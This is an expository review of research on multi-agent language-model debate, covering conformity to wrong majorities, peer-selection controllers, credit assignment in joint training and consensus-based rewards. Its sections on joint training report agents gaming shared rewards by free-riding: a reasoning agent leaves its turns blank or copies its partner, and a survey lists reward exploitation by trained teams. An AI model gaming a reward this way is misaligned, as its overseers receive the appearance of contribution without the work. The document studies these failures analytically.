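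Showing a model its own independent solution next to the peers' responses gave partial protection. When all four peers were wrong on the science questions, this raised accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons. Gemini went from 35% to 55% when it had to name a trusted peer and saw only answers. It scored 90% on the same questions without peers, so the wrong peers still lowered its accuracy by 35 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding misleading cases to the training, which would balance the examples, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had done.

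### Controlling who hears whom

A developer can also reduce conformity without changing the language model's weights. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents DEAR, which trains two small controllers around the debating agents. After each round, one controller decides which peers' responses each agent will read. The other sets temperature and top-p, which control how randomly each agent chooses its words in the next round. Both controllers receive a reward that depends on whether the group's final answer is right.

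The controllers don't see which answers are right during a debate. A text encoder measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *V* agents, the system computes an agent's uncertainty as

uncertainty = V / (V + sum of its similarities to the others)

For three agents, the formula's value ranges from 1, when an agent resembles neither peer, down to 3/5, when all three are identical. It measures disagreement, so three agents who share a mistake appear as certain as three who are right.

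Wu and colleagues measured blind conformity with two rates. The harmful conformity rate covers agents in the minority with a right answer while the majority is wrong, and gives the share who adopt the majority's answer in the next round. The beneficial correction rate is the matching share of wrong minority agents who adopt a right majority's answer. With three agents, both rates concern one agent facing two who agree. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with ordinary debate first and DEAR second:

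| Test | Harmful conformity | Beneficial correction | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.3% → 12.5% | 65.2% → 84.2% | 93.5% → 94.0% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 51.4% → 18.3% | 73.9% → 82.5% | 76.3% → 85.0% |
| School science (ARC-C) | 22.5% → 14.2% | 74.5% → 94.5% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41.7% → 18.3% | 79.3% → 86.7% | 68.8% → 80.8% |

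Harmful conformity fell and beneficial correction rose on every test, so the controllers did more than isolate the agents from each other. DEAR also used about a third as much text as ordinary debate. CortexDebate, an earlier method that chooses peers by the models' confidence, came within 7 points of DEAR on harmful conformity but was 11 to 23 points worse on beneficial correction.

The rates are based on few cases when groups rarely err. On GSM8K, ordinary debate ended in a wrong answer on only about 26 of 400 questions. There is also no control for spontaneous revision, in which agents change their answers without influence from peers. The second controller could reduce such changes directly by making an agent's word choices less random. The debaters' weights never change, so the lower rates describe the debaters and controllers together. Qwen3-8B would presumably conform as before in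 a debate without the controllers.

One recorded debate shows how the selection can work. The agents were asked how many loops a physics diagram contained, given an expression with the factor 1/(4π)⁶. One agent correctly said three, and the other two said six. In the next round, the controller let those two read the first agent's answer but kept the first agent from reading theirs. One of the two then worked out that each loop contributes a factor of 1/(4π)², which gives three loops, and the last agent agreed a round later. But similarity alone doesn't show whether a lone dissenter is right, so the same choice would have shielded a lone agent who was wrong.

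### How each approach can fail

| Approach | What it relies on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer or argument | The model can recognize the better one | The wrong answer is more plausible, or the model can't follow the reasoning |
| Judge the source | Past reliability predicts the current answer | The subject or the peer has changed, or the record is short |
| Choose who is heard | Patterns of agreement indicate useful exchanges | The agents share a mistake, or the controller isolates the wrong agent |

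More capable models are better at judging arguments. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases where it had started in a wrong consensus. In one of the teams, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of such cases. Even a capable model has trouble with claims it can't check. The agents in *Correction or Manipulation?* yielded most to things like citations and credentials, while more forceful wording had less effect.

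A track record can mislead a model when the subject changes. A peer that answered five law questions correctly may do poorly in chemistry, but Zhou and colleagues' scripted peer was right in every subject, so their training never penalized the model for trusting a peer outside the subject of its record. They suggest showing the model past questions that resemble the current one. Five questions are also a small sample. If four peers are each right 60% of the time, there is a 28% chance that at least one will answer all five correctly by luck.

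Choosing which agents' answers the others see works best when the agents make different mistakes. Hu found that models made about 2.2 times as many harmful changes when a wrong panel was unanimous as when its answers were mixed, so hiding some of the repeated votes could help. If no agent has the right answer, selection can't supply it, and an agent has to solve the problem again or consult an outside source.

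*Under the Influence* (2026) describes a system that combines these approaches without any training. It keeps an adviser's arguments away from the agent that acts. In separate conversations, a model extracts the action the adviser recommends, estimates how good the resulting situation would be, and chooses an action without the advice. The system also keeps a running estimate of whether the adviser means to help or mislead. A bad argument therefore can't distort the agent's own first choice, though the agent may still misjudge how good the recommended action is.

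## What changes when several models are trained together for correct answers?

Agents trained together often give better answers as a group, but the main experiments don't show that they get better at keeping a right answer when the majority is wrong. In the training methods described so far, either one model learned from peers that stayed fixed or the debaters didn't learn at all. In joint training, all the agents learn at the same time, so an agent's peers change as it does, and what it writes affects what they write next.

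### Rewarding the agent or the team

A developer training a team of models can reward each one for its own answer or give them all the same reward, usually based on the group's final answer.

The team reward makes it hard to tell how much each message contributed, a problem called credit assignment. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) calls this the central obstacle to training teams from a single final score. Under a shared score, an agent that adds nothing receives the same reward as the one that solved the problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this free-riding among five recurring ways that trained teams exploit their rewards.

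Suppose a strong agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A weaker agent comments on each answer, and the strong agent then gives the team's final answer. If the weaker agent repeats the strong agent's answers, the team gets 80 right. If the weaker agent works out each problem itself, it gets only 60 right. But its objections lead the strong agent to correct 8 wrong answers and change 3 right answers to wrong ones, so the team gets 85 right.

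| What earns the reward | Weaker agent copies | Weaker agent works it out |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer | 80 | 60 |
| The team's final answer | 80 | 85 |
| Its contribution (team's score minus the strong agent's first score) | 0 | 5 |

The individual reward favors copying here. A developer could avoid this by scoring the answer the weaker agent gives before seeing its partner's.

The team reward favors independent work over copying by only 5 points in 100, a difference that chance can easily hide. The weaker agent would need to try each behavior about 460 times before the difference reached twice its standard error. With the contribution reward, about 170 tries at independent work would be enough, because copying always earns exactly 0.

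The weaker agent might also learn to copy before it learns to check. If its early objections fix 4 errors but turn 6 right answers into wrong ones, the team's score falls to 78, and both the team reward and the contribution reward favor copying.

### How agents become lazy

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw one agent stop contributing during training in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. They studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns working on a mathematics problem. Both are the same model with different instructions, and every turn earns the same reward, based on the final answer.

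The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much the probabilities of the next message changed. Before training, the planning agent and the reasoning agent both had substantial influence. By late in training, the reasoning agent's influence had fallen almost to zero, and the agent often left its turn blank or copied or summarized what the planning agent had written.

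The pair also did worse than a single model trained with GRPO. These are average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Qwen2.5 model | Untrained pair | ReMA pair | Single model, GRPO | Pair with the researchers' fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 50.2% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 55.4% | 57.2% | 58.1% | 62.5% |

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the algorithm, which divides each turn's learning signal by the number of turns. If a right answer takes two turns, each gets half of the signal; if it takes four, each gets a quarter. Training therefore reinforces short conversations more strongly, and conversations with a lazy agent tend to be short. They write that short conversations also get smaller penalties for wrong answers, but their formula implies larger ones. The bias toward laziness should therefore be worst on questions that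 the team usually gets right.

Their fixes remove the division, reward messages that influence the next one, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. On a set of olympiad problems, the 7-billion-parameter pair scored 52.3% with all three changes, 47.9% with the division kept, 45.3% without the influence reward, and 50.6% without restarts. But a misleading message also changes what the partner writes, so an influential message isn't necessarily useful.

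A lazy agent defers to other agents but doesn't necessarily conform, because an agent that copies from the start has no answer of its own to give up. The influence measure doesn't count harmful or helpful flips.

Free-riding can look different when agents do different jobs. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced MAGRPO, which extends GRPO to teams with one joint reward, in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that individual rewards must be designed carefully for each role and can set agents against each other. In their coding experiment, one small model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without seeing each other's code. On problems that suited a division of labor, the trained pair passed 71% of tests, compared with 40% for an untrained pair and 63% for a single model about as large as the two combined.

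The joint reward included a bonus when the main function made proper use of the helper. On problems too simple to divide, the main agent sometimes wrapped the helper's function in its own, which added nothing. In other cases it wrote backup logic around the helper's code, which is closer to checking a partner's work. The researchers didn't measure how often either agent relied on a faulty partner.

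### Rewarding each agent's contribution

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, turned the subtraction in the example above into a training method:

credit for an agent = team's result − result without that agent

In one set of experiments, a "thinker" drafts some reasoning and a "solver" reads it and answers. The solver also answers without the draft. If the solver is right both times, the thinker gets no reward.

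On MATH500, this method scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward for all four models trained with GRPO, though each gain on its own is within the margin of error for 500 questions. Results on other tests were mixed. One model's score on AMC 2023 fell from 57.5% to 45.0%, or five problems out of 40. Li and colleagues didn't report how often agents copied each other, so it's unclear whether free-riding became rarer.

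*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the same subtraction to teams with a planner and several workers. This can undervalue agents that duplicate each other. If two agents both find the right answer, the team would still be right if either one were removed, so each earns 0. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) instead uses the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every possible team. Each of the two agents adds 1 when it works alone and 0 when it joins the other, so each earns ½. An agent that never affects the result still earns nothing. The drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of possible teams doubles with each added agent.

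Like an ordinary team reward, these methods give an agent nothing for resisting a wrong majority unless it wins the others over.

### How MAPoRL rewards a discussion

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained agents specifically for multi-agent debate. Most of their experiments used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and gave each agent a separate small set of trainable weights for each turn. Another model, the verifier, scored every answer from 0 to 1 by estimating the probability that it was correct. The verifier was right 91% of the time on school mathematics (GSM8K) and 92% on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another.

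The main reward in the paper counts an answer's own score and the scores of everything the group writes afterward:

reward at turn *t* = [own score at *t* + Σ γᵏ × (average score of all agents at turn *t* + *k*)] / (1 + Σ γᵏ)

The sums run over the remaining turns (*k* = 1, 2 and so on), and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. Suppose an agent's first answer scores only 0.2, but the group's average is 0.6 at the second turn and 0.9 at the third. With γ = 1, the first answer earns (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.57. An agent can therefore gain from a wrong answer that helps the others. At the last turn there are no later answers, so only the agent's own score counts.

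However, the paper's listed training settings include a simpler reward that counts only the agent's own current and later answers. If the experiments used that version, they mostly tested rewarding each agent for its own correct answers.

Park and colleagues also added four optional incentives for changes of answer:

| Weight | Bonus | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| α₀ | The agent corrects its answer although the majority was wrong | The agent drops a right answer when the majority was wrong |
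| α₁ | The agent corrects its answer when the majority was right | The agent drops a right answer although the majority was right |
| β₀ | The agent's answer was wrong, and the majority then becomes right | The agent's answer was wrong, and the majority then becomes wrong |
| β₁ | The agent's answer was right, and the majority then becomes right | The agent's answer was right, and the majority then becomes wrong |

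The α₀ penalty directly targets harmful conformity, and the β₁ bonus rewards persuading others of the truth. The researchers intended β₀ to reward wrong answers that contain useful ideas. Without β₁, it gives an agent a bonus for being wrong just before the group corrects itself, but none for being right.

### Did the incentives reduce harmful flips?

To test the α incentives, Park and colleagues trained agents for two-turn debates with different weights. The percentages are shares of all answers:

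| Weights | Right to wrong, majority wrong | Right to wrong, majority right | Wrong to right, majority wrong | Wrong to right, majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 5.63% | 5.29% | 12.44% | 22.86% |
| α₀ = 2 | 5.63% | 5.00% | 12.41% | 22.72% |
| α₁ = 2 | 5.21% | 2.70% | 12.59% | 21.94% |

The incentive against following a wrong majority did not visibly change how often agents followed one. α₁ had the largest effect, nearly halving how often agents dropped a right answer that most of the others shared. Dropping such an answer moves an agent away from the majority, so this reduction isn't a decline in conformity. Training probably made the agents' answers more stable.

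The researchers report a 17% improvement from setting β₀ to 2, but the groups seem to have simply changed their answers less often. Correct majorities became wrong in 3.7% of cases instead of 5.2%, but wrong majorities also became correct less often, in 3.5% instead of 4.5%.

All of these agents had MAPoRL training, so the comparisons show only what the incentives added. Park and colleagues report separately that trained agents changed from right to wrong answers less often as a debate went on. That is encouraging, but they did not control for agents revising their answers spontaneously.

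### Better debates without better solo answers

The case for MAPoRL is stronger on accuracy. The researchers trained only the second and later turns, so trained and untrained groups began with the same answers. They then tested groups of three on a different task from the one used in training:

| Task in training → task in test | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI → GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
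| | Trained | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K → ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| | Trained | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The 8-point advantage on GSM8K is well beyond chance, while the 4-point advantage on ANLI is about the size of the margin of error. Training hardly changed how well the models answered alone. The untrained model scored 60.9% on GSM8K, and the versions trained for the second and third turns scored 60.4% and 61.1%. The agents therefore learned something about how to use a discussion.

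The agents may have learned to rely on the verifier's scores. From the second turn on, the prompt showed each agent the score of every answer, including its own, and described the scores as generally reliable. The verifier was right far more often than the agents, so adopting the highest-scoring answer would have been a good strategy regardless of how the agents judged each other's reasoning.

In one published debate, three trained agents had to work out how many limbs a person grows in 15 days with a new arm every three days and a new leg every five. They answered 2, 12 and 4, and the verifier scored all three answers below 0.2. On the next turn, all three agents correctly answered 8. They had no right answer to copy, so they must have solved the problem again, but the low scores had indicated that all three answers were probably wrong. A researcher could separate these effects by repeating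 the debates with the scores hidden.

Park and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the best tenth of 12,800 debates between untrained models, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 11 points at both the second and third turns. KAIROS likewise found that supervised fine-tuning made models do worse among peers, though its training examples contained only short answers.

### The argument for training both partners

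Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue that agents need partners who learn too. In the two-turn version, each agent first chooses either to collaborate by contributing exploratory ideas or to work independently. Collaborating earns R_col, and working independently earns a higher reward, R_ind. If both agents collaborate at the first turn, each earns R_syn at the second. Otherwise, the best choice at the second turn is to work independently, which earns another R_ind.

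| | Partner collaborates | Partner works independently |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent collaborates** | R_col + R_syn | R_col + R_ind |
| **Agent works independently** | 2R_ind | 2R_ind |

If a fixed partner collaborates with probability π, the agent does best to collaborate when

π × (R_syn − R_ind) ≥ R_ind − R_col

With R_syn = 1, R_ind = 0.6 and R_col = 0.45, collaborating is worthwhile if the partner collaborates at least 37.5% of the time. If R_col is only 0.3, the partner has to collaborate at least 75% of the time.

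When both agents learn, and the training slightly favors keeping their choices varied, they settle on collaboration if

R_syn > 3R_ind − 2R_col

This version comes from the paper's proof; the main text swaps two of the symbols. The right-hand side is 0.9 in the first example, so the agents collaborate, and 1.2 in the second, so they don't.

The second condition is the first with π set to just over one half. In the two-turn game, joint training therefore leads to collaboration only where training against a fixed partner who collaborates just over half the time would too. Joint training showed an advantage in simulations with 10 and 20 turns. Two learning agents collaborated much more than an agent facing a partner who collaborated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, which tended to avoid collaborating.

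This result is about a game with two moves, not language models. Park and colleagues didn't train a comparison language model by reinforcement learning against fixed debaters. The game also defines collaboration as good, but in a real debate an agent may cooperate by accepting a mistake.

### Training a critic to disagree

Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ACC-Collab*, gave two agents different jobs. An actor answers the question, a critic comments, and the actor revises its answer, for five rounds in all. The agents learn from preference pairs, which the researchers make as follows:

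1. The actor and critic discuss a question normally.
2. At each round, a program also has them write alternative replies, using prompts that steer them toward the right answer or toward a wrong one.
3. The program simulates another round several times from each reply and records how often the actor ends up right.
4. If a reply steered toward the right answer raises this rate enough, it becomes the preferred response and the normal reply the rejected one. If a reply steered toward a wrong answer lowers the rate enough, the normal reply becomes the preferred one.
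5. DPO trains the critic on its pairs, and then the actor on pairs made with the trained critic.

In effect, this rewards the team for being correct, because a comment counts as good if it leads the actor to the right answer, and repeating the actor's mistake has little value. In examples that Estornell and colleagues read, untrained critics were too agreeable to change the actor's answer, while trained critics disagreed more and gave more detailed feedback. They didn't count how often critics objected to right answers, so the critics may have learned to object more in general.

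The trained actor's writing looked much the same as before, but its answers were more accurate. On some tests they were more accurate even in the first round, before the critic gave any feedback, so part of the team's gain did not come from discussion.

### Rewarding correctness, and getting agreement

In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained models to use good suggestions and reject bad ones. The partner, GPT-4o, made suggestions throughout a 15-turn conversation and was not trained. The learning model, Llama 3 8B, earned rewards for correctness and never for agreement.

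One task uses four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9. The group has to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is U and 9. A partner might make the common mistake of suggesting 8, which can't test the rule because any letter is allowed behind an even number.

The researchers' method, ICR, adds a penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning:

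objective = task reward − λ₁ × (distance from a reference model) − λ₂ × (distance from the model's own behavior when told that the suggestion cannot help)

To compute the last term, the program adds a statement to the prompt that the partner's suggestion will definitely not improve the result. It then measures how much this changes the probability of the reply the model has already written. The probability should change a lot if the model follows the suggestion only because a partner made it, and little if the reply has another basis. The best value of λ₂ was 0.2. At 0.01 the model was worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and at 1.0 it favored consistency over solving the task.

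ICR scored 0.88 for accuracy on the card task, compared with 0.81 for standard reinforcement learning. In a second task, models worked out the weights of colored blocks, and a combined score for correctness and shared beliefs rose from 7.4 to 14.1. Agreement in the second task rose even when the researchers counted shared beliefs without correcting for accuracy. In the card task, their measure of "common ground" counts new types of solution raised in the conversation, so it is weak evidence of agreement.

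The ICR model's higher scores depend partly on its partner's suggestions. In a smaller test with 50 conversations per task, hiding GPT-4o's suggestions cut the model's scores to 0.75 on the cards and 7.2 on the blocks. With suggestions from an untrained Llama 3 8B, the ICR model scored 0.80 and 8.5, so it benefited even from a weak partner, though much less than from a strong one. Nath and Krishnaswamy don't report separately how often it accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, so its resistance and utility are unknown.

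### What joint training adds to practice with scripted peers

A model trained with partners that respond to it, rather than with scripted peers, can learn that a clear explanation persuades others, or that agreeing with a mistake spreads it. ACC-Collab's critics are the best example, since their training depended on how the actor responded.

Joint training is less suited to teaching resistance, because the developer loses control over how often peers are wrong. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. An agent is right while both peers are wrong on 9.6% of questions, and wrong while both are right on 14.4%, so following the peers is the right choice 1.5 times as often as resisting them. If training raises every agent's accuracy to 90%, the shares become 0.9% and 8.1%, and following is right nine times as often. Rewarding correct answers could therefore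 teach agents to defer more as their team improves. Shared errors would change these ratios. A developer could counter the growing deference by mixing scripted wrong peers into the later stages of training.

### Do teams learn habits that fail with strangers?

Agents that always train together might come to rely on each other's strengths. For example, an agent gains little by checking the answers of a partner that is nearly always right. If it stops checking, a less reliable partner could easily mislead it.

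ACC-Collab offers the most direct evidence on this question, because Estornell and colleagues also paired each trained agent with an untrained partner. These are average accuracies over their five tests:

| Model | Debate among untrained agents | Trained actor, untrained critic | Untrained actor, trained critic | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 78.7% | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 75.0% |
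| Gemma 2 2B | 70.6% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 72.7% |

The trained actors kept most of their advantage when an untrained copy of the same model replaced their usual critic, and the smallest actor lost none of it. These agents therefore don't seem to have depended on a private code. But the untrained copy was still similar to the critic it replaced, and the actors' better first answers would help them with any partner. Estornell and colleagues also trained and tested each team on the same kinds of questions.

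MAPoRL's agents trained in pairs and still did well in groups of three, but the third agent had the same training. Their success on new tasks doesn't show that they could work with new partners. Nath and Krishnaswamy also leave unfamiliar partners as a question for future work. A researcher could train several teams separately and then swap their members. If mixed teams did worse than the originals although every agent was just as accurate alone, the agents would have learned habits that depend on their original teammates. Testing the same agents with scripted peers, some right and some wrong, would show whether those habits include trusting a partner too much.

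## What do models learn when the reward is agreement with the group?

With a consensus reward, several copies of a model answer a question, and a program treats their most common answer as if it were correct. Training then makes the model more likely to give that answer. This method needs neither an answer key nor a verifier like MAPoRL's.

The method can improve a model only if majorities are right more often than dissenters. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, using 2,226 replies to 742 problems. Replies that agreed with the majority were right 68% of the time, and the rest 28%. High-confidence replies were right 52% of the time and low-confidence replies 33%, so the models' own confidence was a weaker guide than agreement with the majority. The first comparison probably overstates the majority's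 advantage, because it seems to include unanimous groups, which tend to form on easy questions and contain no dissenters.

### How a debate becomes training data

Samanta and colleagues call their method Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, or MACA. It has four steps:

1. Three copies of a model answer a question separately.
2. Each copy reads the other two solutions and answers again.
3. A program finds the most common second-round answer and sorts the second-round replies into a majority and a minority.
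4. The model trains on the sorted replies, normally with the peers' first-round solutions still in the prompt.

The researchers tried four ways of doing the last step ("MV" stands for majority vote):

| Variant | How it uses the majority |
|---|---|
| MV-SFT | Imitates the majority replies and ignores the others |
| MV-GRPO | Has the model write new replies and rewards those that give the majority answer |
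| MV-DPO | Pairs majority replies with minority replies to the same question and favors the majority |
| MV-KTO | Treats each majority reply as good and each minority reply as bad, without pairing them |

The consensus reward in MV-GRPO is simple:

reward = 1 if the reply gives the debate's majority answer, and 0 otherwise

In one debate, the copies had to work out how far a driver could go on a 12-gallon tank if she had used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. One untrained copy gave the right answer, 300 miles, but the majority answer was 48. New replies would get a reward of 1 for saying 48 and 0 for saying 300, so training on this question would make the right answer less likely.

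The program fixes the majority answer before training starts, so the copies can't increase their reward by agreeing on a new answer, as they could if the reward depended on their peers' current answers. Within one round of training, the program rewards the copies for matching a fixed set of answers, some of which are wrong.

A model can still earn the reward by following its peers, because their first-round solutions are in the prompt and often contain the majority answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examines groups of three untrained agents that started with a 2–1 split and became unanimous after debate. Depending on the model, 73% to 83% of these groups ended on the answer that two agents had given at the start. When the unanimous answer was wrong, it also came most often from this initial majority. Copying both peers when they agree is therefore a good way to earn the consensus reward,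 whether or not they are right.

Another of MACA's debates shows how this reward can favor a wrong answer. A couple must reach the airport, an hour away, two hours before their 8:00 pm flight, so they should leave by 5:00 pm. The three copies of the model answered 7:00, 9:00 and 5:00. After reading the others' answers, the first copy switched to 9:00. The third kept 5:00 and explained that the others had added the travel time instead of subtracting it. Under MACA's rule, 9:00 is the majority answer, so training would favor the first copy's new answer over the third copy's correct one.

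Samanta and colleagues write that training corrects such cases even though the data contain bad examples. This is possible if examples where the majority is right outnumber the bad ones. The training curves suggest that the model learns mainly by making minority replies less likely, while majority replies gain little or no probability.

### How much did the models improve?

The researchers trained four small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 1,500 questions at a time and tested them on 500 others. They compressed the models' weights to four bits each and cut off every reply at 256 tokens, to make the training affordable. These are the accuracies of the vote after debate on MATH, a set of competition problems:

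| Model | Untrained | MV-SFT | MV-GRPO | MV-KTO | MV-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 32.4% | 37.1% | 39.0% | 46.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3B | 37.8% | 35.3% | 48.3% | 52.9% | 51.9% |
| Phi 4B | 44.4% | 45.5% | 49.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 8B | 32.8% | 34.1% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 59.7% |

Imitation helped little. Preference training (MV-DPO) did best for three of the models, perhaps because it also uses the minority replies as examples of what to avoid. Much of the improvement appeared before any discussion. After MV-DPO, a single copy of Llama 8B scored 46.0% on these problems, up from 22.9%.

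Training on majority answers worked about as well as training on true ones. Samanta and colleagues trained each model by each method with both kinds of label, on MATH and on school mathematics (GSM8K). In 32 comparisons of debate accuracy, majority labels did better in 15, true labels did better in 16, and one was a tie. A few of the gaps seem to come from failed training runs rather than from the labels. For example, Llama 3B scored 51.8% on MATH after KTO with majority labels but only 15.8% with true labels, far below its untrained score.

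Taking the majority answer after the debate also seemed to work better than taking it before, as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does. With DPO, the debate version improved single copies of the model more in all eight comparisons. But that version also put peers' solutions in the training prompt, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

### Self-consistency is different from conformity

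MACA made copies agree much more often. For Qwen 2B on GSM8K, the share of debates that ended in unanimity rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Cases where no two copies agreed fell from 45.6% to 19.8%, and unreadable replies fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. (An appendix puts the first unreadable figure at 11%.)

Samanta and colleagues describe their goal as self-consistency, meaning that a model gives the same answer when it solves a problem several times. They estimate it from independent samples:

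self-consistency = share of samples that give the most common answer

The measure of agreement in a debate has the same form, but it counts the copies' answers after they have read each other's. Agreement in a debate can therefore rise because of conformity, which can't affect independent samples.

Suppose a model gives its favorite answer 60% of the time and spreads the rest across many others. Three copies will all give the favorite on 0.6³, or 22%, of attempts. If training raises the 60% to 90%, they will all give it 73% of the time without seeing each other's answers. If the model instead stays at 60% but learns to switch whenever the other two copies agree against it, the copies will end up unanimous on the favorite 65% of the time. The two kinds of training would produce similar agreement rates, but the first model should be harder to mislead, while the second yields to any two peers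 who agree.

### Why did MACA's copies agree more?

Copies of a model might agree more after training because they give readable answers, because they are more consistent or more accurate on their own, or because they defer to each other. The published figures for Qwen 2B on GSM8K help distinguish between some of these causes.

Readability explains at most about a third of the rise in unanimity. An unreadable reply can't match any other, so a group containing one can't be unanimous. Unreadable replies from the untrained model would have affected the most groups if each fell in a different group, leaving 59% of groups able to agree. The 13.4% of all groups that did agree would then be 23% of the groups that could. If the remaining groups would have agreed at the same rate with readable replies, perfect readability would have raised unanimity by about 10 points, compared with the actual rise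 of 30.

Nearly half of the rise in agreement can't be conformity, because it appeared before the copies had read one another's answers. After training, they were unanimous on 27.2% of questions in the first round, about twice the untrained copies' rate after a debate.

The remaining 16 points appeared between the first round and the second. Some copies may have found their own mistakes, some may have finished a solution with a peer's help, and some may have simply agreed with the others. Samanta and colleagues don't count changes of answer by direction, so we can't separate these explanations using their data. The vote's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 58.5%, much less than agreement did. Either consistency or deference would produce this pattern, because each can move individual answers toward the one that would have won the vote anyway.

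Comparing debate with a control without peers, before and after consensus training, would show how much of the extra agreement depends on peers. *Who Convinced Whom?* includes this comparison for models without that training. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of groups that started out divided were unanimous if they debated, compared with about 36% if they only reflected.

It would also help to know how many right answers the group loses after one of its agents has found them. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that, on hard arithmetic problems, at least one of several untrained copies of Ministral 8B found the right answer 53.0% of the time, but the team's final answer was right only 20.7% of the time. Part of that gap would exist without any discussion, because a right answer that only one agent has gets outvoted. The rest would be a direct sign that discussion does harm, and a good consensus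 method should shrink it.

### What the 256-token limit hides

The limit on reply length makes the accuracy gains hard to interpret as well. Samanta and colleagues tested single copies again with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off none of their replies. Each cell shows accuracy before and after training:

| Model and test | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, MATH | 11.6% → 26.8% | 38.9% → 45.2% |
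| Qwen 2B, GSM8K | 25.9% → 52.7% | 48.9% → 71.3% |
| Llama 3B, MathQA | 29.1% → 45.8% | 45.8% → 60.8% |

On MATH, raising the length limit helped the untrained Qwen more than training did. The trained models had learned to write shorter solutions, which helps a lot when the limit is tight. On the other two tests, most of the gain from training remained under the longer limit, so those models had learned more than how to write shorter solutions.

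The researchers estimate that 69% to 100% of the gains came from better reasoning rather than from finishing more replies, including all of Qwen's gain on MATH. Qwen's figure is hard to believe because, in their tests of a version trained on three datasets, doubling the limit to 512 tokens raised the untrained Qwen's score on MATH from 10.4% to 32.8%. The tests with longer limits used single copies of the model, so they don't show how often trained copies would agree in a debate if they all had room to finish their replies.

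### Did the models learn to use their peers?

The most useful experiment for studying conformity compares MV-DPO with and without peers' solutions in the training prompt. Averaged over the four models and two tests, single copies were about equally accurate (51.5% after training with peers' solutions and 51.9% after training without them). Reading peers' solutions then raised the accuracy of individual answers by about 6 points in models trained with such solutions and about 3 points in models trained without them.

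The extra benefit varied widely. On MATH, reading peers' responses raised Llama 8B's score by 11.4 points if it had trained with peers and by 1.6 points if it had not. Phi 4B's MATH score fell by 1.6 points when it read peers' responses after training with peers.

Training with peers evidently changed how most of the models used a peer's solution, but a model could gain either by checking solutions or by following the majority more often. Following the majority would make individual answers more accurate without improving the vote. Training with peers raised the final accuracy of individual answers by 2.3 points and that of the vote by only 1.0, as one would expect if some of the benefit came from deference. Researchers could test this by comparing the individual answers after debate with the vote before it. If the individual answers are more accurate, the copies of the model must have done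 more than adopt the majority's answer.

The Llama 3B results are stronger evidence of a change. On GSM8K, reading peers' responses lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 57.3% to 49.2%. After one round of training, reading them raised accuracy from 64.6% to 68.7%. If resistance and utility had both stayed the same, the trained model's accuracy with peers could have been at most 55% under the formula, whatever their original values, so at least one of them must have increased.

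The increase may not mean less conformity. A right answer followed by a reply that hit the length limit counts as a loss of resistance, and training made such replies rarer. The published algorithm also shows each copy its peers' solutions in the second round but not its own first answer. If the experiments followed it exactly, a copy could drop a right answer simply by solving the problem again and making a mistake.

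### Training agents to stay different

Other researchers have used majority answers as labels while trying to prevent too much agreement. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained repeatedly on its own majority answers soon settles into a narrow range of responses and stops improving. One of their measures of diversity is 1 minus the share of agents who give the majority answer. By that measure, a rise in the share from 60% to 80% is a loss of diversity, while Samanta and colleagues count it as progress.

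Their method starts with copies of one model and divides them into three generators, which answer first, and three critics, which read a summary of the other answers and respond. The agents debate 500 questions without an answer key. Each agent then trains by imitation on its own responses:

- A generator learns from its first answers that match the final majority.
- A critic learns from whole debates in which its last answer matches the final majority. Some start with a different answer and switch, and others start with the majority's answer and keep it. A weight, *w*, sets the proportion of switches.

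A critic can therefore learn to keep its answer against the majority only from debates in which the other agents came to agree with it. If it kept the right answer but lost the vote, that debate does not appear in its training data.

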